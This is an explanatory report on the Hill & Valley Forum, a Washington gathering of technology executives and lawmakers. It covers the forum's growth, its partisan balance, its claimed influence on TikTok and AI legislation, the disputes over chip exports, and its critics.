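Helberg claimed in his 2025 interview with TBPN that the forum was growing tenfold each year, but attendance cannot have grown that fast. Tenfold yearly growth from 100 guests in 2022 would have meant 100,000 in 2025, when the main room held 450.

A tenfold increase over the whole period is more believable. If 1,000 people came in 2026, attendance had grown from 100 to 1,000 in four years, or by about 78 percent a year. Asparouhov's lower estimate of 40 people at the first dinner would put the growth at about 124 percent a year. Both calculations rely on the organizers' forecast for 2026, because no headcount seems to have appeared after the event. Helberg may have been exaggerating, or thinking of something other than guests, such as the online audience.

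The forum's format changed as well as the size of the room. Between 2023 and 2026, it went from a few speeches over dinner, which the public learned about through leaks, to 25 sessions on a public stage.

### The podcast, policy papers and other activities

Asparouhov had promised a podcast at the time of the 2023 dinner, and the founders started one that mixes interviews with recordings from the forums. In a typical interview, from May 2024, Helberg and Botha talked for 52 minutes with Erik Torenberg, whose company Turpentine distributes the show. *The Hill & Valley* (Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett, 2025) had reached 37 episodes by May 3, 2025, when the founders posted a batch of recordings from that year's forum. Those were still the newest episodes in June 2026, so the podcast seems to have lapsed, and the organizers now rely on livestreams and on video clips on their website.

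It is less certain that the organizers released their planned policy papers. In the January 2026 interview, Garrett and Asparouhov said they would release joint papers at the March event on the risk of losing the biotech supply chain to China. They presented this as a change of purpose, from a place to meet people to a place that develops policy. The press release two weeks before the event listed a session on biotech supply chains but no papers. News reports from the day and the forum's home page do not mention any either. The organizers may have circulated something privately, but they more likely dropped or postponed the plan.

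Little detail is available about the small-group discussions and foreign delegations that the foundation lists among its activities. The Hill & Valley Forum's home page gives no dates, destinations or participants for either, and its wording did not change between July and September 2026. The closest thing to a documented delegation is a recent collaboration with the Future Investment Initiative, a large investment conference in Saudi Arabia. TBPN Digest mentions the collaboration but does not say what it involved.

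The Post reported that the 2022 dinner led to several other small private dinners, which became "a quiet back channel" between technology leaders and sympathetic lawmakers, including Mike Gallagher and Senators Rick Scott and Bob Menendez. Those dinners took place before the foundation's website existed, and there is no public record of the foundation organizing any since.

By early September 2026, the organizers had posted on the home page that visitors should check back for details of a 2027 forum, but they had not announced a date, venue or speakers.

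## Stated aims, the bipartisan claim and influence on policy

### What the founders want

Helberg told Axios in July 2025 that the forum was "the Rosetta Stone", after the inscribed slab that helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs. The comparison implies that officials and technology founders already had compatible interests but mostly misread each other, and so needed help understanding each other more than help negotiating.

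The founders' larger aim is to respond to China's civil-military fusion, although the US government usually has to ask companies for help that the Chinese government can require. House Speaker Mike Johnson's 2026 keynote, published by his office, was largely such a request. He told the executives that free enterprise gave them the right to spend their money as they saw fit, then asked them to build in the United States, invest in American workers and keep their technology American.

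Founders are more likely to take on government work if their peers respect it, and Helberg thinks the forum has helped build that respect. He told the Post, in the report carried by the Daily Herald, that his circle was a "small cult that has grown into a movement". Newcomer reported that when he opened the 2025 forum, he said it had turned "the 2021 counter-culture" into the mainstream. Trae Stephens of Anduril went further in 2026, saying that companies were free to stay away from government work but that there was "no moral neutrality in that decision", according to Responsible Statecraft.

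It is hard to say how much of this change the forum caused. The Post gave other reasons for the industry's new interest in government contracts, including falling venture capital returns and the cost of competing in AI. Asparouhov himself says only that the forum encouraged a trend that had already begun.

The organizers' two descriptions of the forum from 2026 are hard to reconcile. On the Hill & Valley Forum's website, they say that early conversations showed the need for a "neutral, credible forum". In their March press release, which Weekly Voice carried as *The Hill & Valley Forum Announces New Slate of Speakers* (2026), they call it a "bipartisan, bicoastal alliance of technology accelerationists", meaning people who want technology developed faster. An alliance of accelerationists is not neutral on whether AI companies should slow down, because it has already decided that they should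 not.

"Neutral" may have a narrower meaning here. In *Silicon Valley and D.C. Are United on the Future of Tech*, Angell (2026) called the forum neutral ground for venture capital firms that compete for the same companies. That seems fair, and Angell put the crowd at more than 1,500 people, which is large enough to include many rivals. On the pace of technology and the threat from China, the press release describes the forum more accurately.

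China has been a theme since 2023, but the topics linked to it keep changing. The 2022 dinner was about defense startups, and the 2023 dinner was mainly about TikTok. The New York Times, in a report reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun, said the 2024 forum would focus on encouraging a harder line on China's progress in AI. In 2025 Helberg spoke in his opening remarks of a "reindustrialization revolution", according to the podcast notes by Helberg and colleagues.

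The move from AI to manufacturing makes practical sense because AI needs data centers, which need chips, electricity and building permits. Jack Clark of Anthropic joked about this on stage in 2024, asking who knew that the path to artificial general intelligence "lay through US permit reform". The wider agenda also gave more companies a reason to attend.

### Speakers by party

The organizers have not published a reliable list of elected speakers for any year. The table below counts the politicians named in news reports or the organizers' recordings. It includes dinner speakers and Representative Jay Obernolte, whom the Times named in advance as the opening speaker for 2024.

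| Forum | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Reported total on stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 (Johnson, Thune, Graham, Young, Calvert, Obernolte) | 3 (Schumer, Booker, Torres) | 1 (Sinema) | 19 |
| 2025 | 3 (Johnson, Hagerty, Ernst) | 1 (Reed) | 0 | 10 |
| 2026 | 3 (Johnson, Banks, Scott) | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

Republicans outnumber Democrats by twelve to four, but the count misses about half of the elected speakers in 2024 and six of the ten in 2025. Some lists of the 2024 speakers add Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat. Reporters also tend to name party leaders, and Republicans controlled the House throughout this period and the Senate from January 2025. Still, about two-thirds of the missing speakers would have to be Democrats for the parties to be level across 2024 and 2025.

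The Democrats who took part included Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate at the time, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Several guests in 2025 independently named Ritchie Torres as the member of Congress who best understood the technology industry, according to TBPN Digest. TBPN reported an even split at that year's dinner, with 17 from each party, which suggests that the organizers can balance the parties when they control the seating.

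The organizers have been less careful about balance on stage. The 2024 forum closed with a video message from Donald Trump, six months before the presidential election. Trump thanked the audience for "keeping your chin up" and promised to make the country "bigger, better, stronger than ever before". Responsible Statecraft reported that he also mentioned a "very productive" meeting about AI with Helberg. News accounts mention no message from President Biden, who had signed the TikTok law a week earlier.

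The forum co-hosted the Trump administration's AI summit in July 2025. In January 2026, organizers said administration officials were asking to speak at the next forum, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Palantir execs to headline Hill & Valley Forum* (2026). In an openly partisan keynote that March, Johnson praised Republican tax cuts and attacked "the green energy failures of the last administration".

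The forum is bipartisan in that senior people from both parties attend, but its public events have favored Republicans, and since 2024 Trump in particular. The organizers could reasonably say that a forum about government has to deal with whoever is in power. That does not explain the 2024 video, because Democrats then held the White House and the Senate.

### China, AI rules and the AI companies

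Speakers from both parties agree that China is a dangerous competitor. In 2026 Senator Rick Scott told the audience that China's government "wants to destroy our way of life", as Munis reported. Democrats at the forum have also treated China as a rival, but they have been less settled on what the United States should do about AI at home.

Senator Cory Booker's 2024 panel with Clark, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Andrew Ng is the best-documented discussion of this kind. Responsible Statecraft treated Booker's praise for the three men as proof that Congress was happy to free AI from oversight. The transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power* shows more mixed views. Booker said that he was "almost tired of" fears about artificial general intelligence and complained about slow regulators, but he also said that social media needed regulation and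 asked the panelists more than once which AI rules they wanted.

He got few suggestions. Ng wanted to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, but not the underlying models. He compared regulating models to asking solar panel makers to guarantee that every electrical appliance is safe. He also accused companies that had spent billions on training models of using shifting safety concerns to attack open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Wang's greatest fear was that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies would use AI too little.

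Clark's answers are the most surprising, because Anthropic presents itself as a company concerned with AI safety. He asked for tests to keep companies from releasing systems that could help a hostile group do harm, but otherwise thought the country could "mostly rely on existing regulations". He said the greatest risk was failing to use the technology. He did not raise the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI, although Booker's opening question gave him the chance. Booker said he had expected the panelists to propose some limits.

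The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, said in his introduction that the discussion had left him "a bit uneasy". Labenz, who describes himself as a fan of Anthropic, thought too much of it assumed a contest between nations. He wanted decisions about AI to be based on its practical value and careful analysis of its risks.

Safety got even less attention in 2025. Newcomer reported that leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic supported much of the "America-first vision" without their earlier talk of AI safety. OpenAI's Kevin Weil said he did not want the best open-weights model to be Chinese, referring to models whose trained parameters are free to download. In *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast*, Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett also listed executives from Google and Nvidia as headliners.

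Angell noted that Anthropic was absent from the 2026 forum. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it did not want its AI model, Claude, used for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, which cut it off from military contractors. It is not clear whether the organizers left Anthropic out or the company chose to stay away.

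Investors and executives in the lobby told Responsible Statecraft that the Pentagon was going too far, but few companies were saying so loudly in public. An executive at a venture capital firm said the companies wanted to protect their "honeymoon" with the Trump administration, and that under another administration "they might be speaking a little louder". Bringing the two sides together is supposed to encourage candor, but the companies' hopes for contracts seem to have limited it here.

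### The claim that each forum led to legislation

According to TBPN Digest, Garrett said in 2025 that conversations at every previous forum had led directly to at least one piece of legislation. The summary names no bills, and "piece of legislation" could mean a bill that was introduced but never became law.

A bill promoted at the forum did not necessarily originate there. In 2025 Senator Bill Hagerty promoted upcoming cryptocurrency legislation in his speech, according to The Hill & Valley Forum's *Senator Bill Hagerty* (2025). He probably meant the GENIUS Act, which regulates digital coins tied to the dollar and became law that July. He had introduced the first version in February, before the forum met.

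At the 2026 forum, Stephens complained that "the government isn't legislating much of anything at all", as Munis reported. He was exaggerating, but his remark doesn't fit well with Garrett's claim.

The TikTok divest-or-ban law is the strongest candidate for a law the forum influenced. The Post reported that the forum's group had helped draft and promote it. Mike Gallagher, the bill's co-sponsor, was close to the forum, and Helberg had lobbied Congress heavily for the bill. After Biden signed the law in April 2024, Helberg posted photographs of himself with Gallagher, Johnson and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, and called them "heroes".

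Most of this evidence concerns Helberg's personal campaign, which would probably have gone ahead without the forum. The Post identifies no provision that he or his associates wrote, and it describes his warnings about the app as "largely undocumented". Others, including officials in the Trump and Biden administrations, had been pressing for action for years.

Sponsors' links to the forum were not enough to get a bill passed. In March 2023 Senators Mark Warner and John Thune, who both have connections to the forum, introduced a broader bill that would have let the government ban foreign technology, but it stalled. A year later the House passed the TikTok bill by 352 votes to 65. That margin suggests a broad shift in Congress, which Helberg contributed to but can hardly have caused alone. The 2024 forum met a week after Biden signed the law, too late to affect its passage.

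The law's supporters had little control over its enforcement. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok briefly went offline in the United States. Trump, who had opposed the bill, then took office and repeatedly postponed enforcement. The law did force a change of ownership, but a year late and on terms that Trump approved. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX as its leading investors. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, about the most the law allows.

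### The AI agenda

The forum's supporters turned to AI as soon as the TikTok campaign ended. The Times reported that technology executives planned to use the 2024 forum to lobby directly against AI regulations they considered onerous. They also wanted more government spending on AI research and looser immigration rules for AI experts.

On the day of that forum, the Post reported that Helberg and his associates were preparing an executive order to dismantle Biden's AI rules if Trump won a second term. Those rules set up safety reviews for the next generation of AI models. The group also planned to push for AI grants and contracts that could benefit many of its members, and was designing legislation to move the AI supply chain to domestic manufacturers. The Post's sources spoke anonymously about private discussions, and Helberg declined to comment on the order.

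Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Helberg's group had reportedly wanted this, but its draft does not appear to be public, so nobody can compare it with what Trump signed. The Republican Party's platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, and many others in the party wanted it.

The executives' other requests had mixed results. Responsible Statecraft credited the alliance between Washington and Silicon Valley with several gains in the first year of Trump's term, including more investment in drones and weapons-buying reforms that suit the industry. Johnson told the 2026 audience that "the people in this room" would benefit from new tax deductions for research and capital investment. On immigration, however, Trump acted against their request in September 2025 by imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled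 foreigners.

The forum's influence is difficult to separate from that of ordinary lobbying. More than 450 organizations reported lobbying on AI in 2023, according to a count cited by the Times, and many of the companies at the forum have their own lobbyists. An executive who meets a senator there may already have a meeting scheduled with the senator's staff that week.

Johnson's speech is the clearest statement of what the forum's political allies want on AI. He promised a single national framework that would protect children and creators and avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". He said Congress would rely on existing structures and regulate "only where we must". He also wanted to sell American AI systems to allies and keep them from rivals.

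Congress has not enacted that framework. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which goes well beyond the light regulation Johnson described.

### The split over chip exports

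By 2026 the shared hostility to China hid a disagreement about trade. Nvidia had recently received approval from the US and Chinese governments to sell advanced AI chips to China, and Munis called the company the "unnamed culprit throughout the conference". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been a headliner a year earlier.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. The bill would make chip companies certify that American customers had a chance to buy advanced chips before the companies exported them. Exports to "countries of concern" would also need a license. Banks was defending the proposal after Congress had left it out of its annual defense bill in December 2025. He was also at odds with the Republican administration, which had approved Nvidia's sales.

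The argument became more urgent a week before the forum, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Johnson did not name Nvidia or China when he asked companies to accept "some minor constraints", but Munis took the speech as part of this debate.

Speakers' views on exports tended to match their business interests. Keith Rabois said Khosla Ventures would not consider investing in China. Shyam Sankar of Palantir agreed with Banks about defensive measures but also wanted the country to "play offense." Neither firm loses much by taking this position, whereas Nvidia would lose sales.

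They also disagreed about how capable China is. Sankar said the Chinese have AI only because of "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Two years earlier, on Booker's panel, Clark had said underestimating Chinese inventiveness would be "chronically stupid", and that Chinese researchers were already finding ways around export controls. If Sankar is right, tighter controls could keep China well behind, whereas Clark's view implies that controls may slow China down but will also push its researchers to become more efficient.

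### The critics and Helberg's reply

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Post that the group had pushed to ban a whole social media platform "on the speculation of self-interested tech millionaires". He also thought they talked about AI as a danger to humanity when they really wanted public money and no interference. "Doomsday-ing is good marketing," he said. He thought the government should first properly fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory central to evaluating AI, whose buildings had leaks and mold.

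The charge of self-interest is well founded, given the investments involved. His point about doomsday talk applies less well to the forum. The AI executives on Booker's panel played down fears of AI itself, and the catastrophe speakers usually invoked was defeat by China. One 2024 topic was "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor".

Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Times that the push to slow China down is paired with "minimal friction and regulation" for American companies. Once legislators accept that the United States is in a race, any rule that slows an American company looks like help for China, whatever harm the rule was meant to prevent.

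Booker's panel illustrates her point. He suggested that the United States and its allies were putting limits on AI while China "doesn't have those rules", and asked whether this gave China an advantage. But China's binding rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had been in force since August 2023. Ng had already warned that "stifling regulations" would lead other countries to buy their AI elsewhere. That could happen, and it is a reason to examine the drawbacks of each rule, but the panel did not discuss any rule in detail.

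Helberg called criticism of the group's motives "unhealthy" and answered it with his comparison to the arms makers of the Second World War. Stephens similarly recalled in 2026 that President Roosevelt had enlisted Ford to build more than 18,000 bombers. Helberg's comparison is a fair answer to Calo, because a company can profit from a policy that is also good for the country. It does not answer Kak, because American industry outproduced its enemies in that war under far more regulation than anyone at the forum has proposed. The government taxed excess profits heavily, controlled prices and decided which factories got scarce materials.
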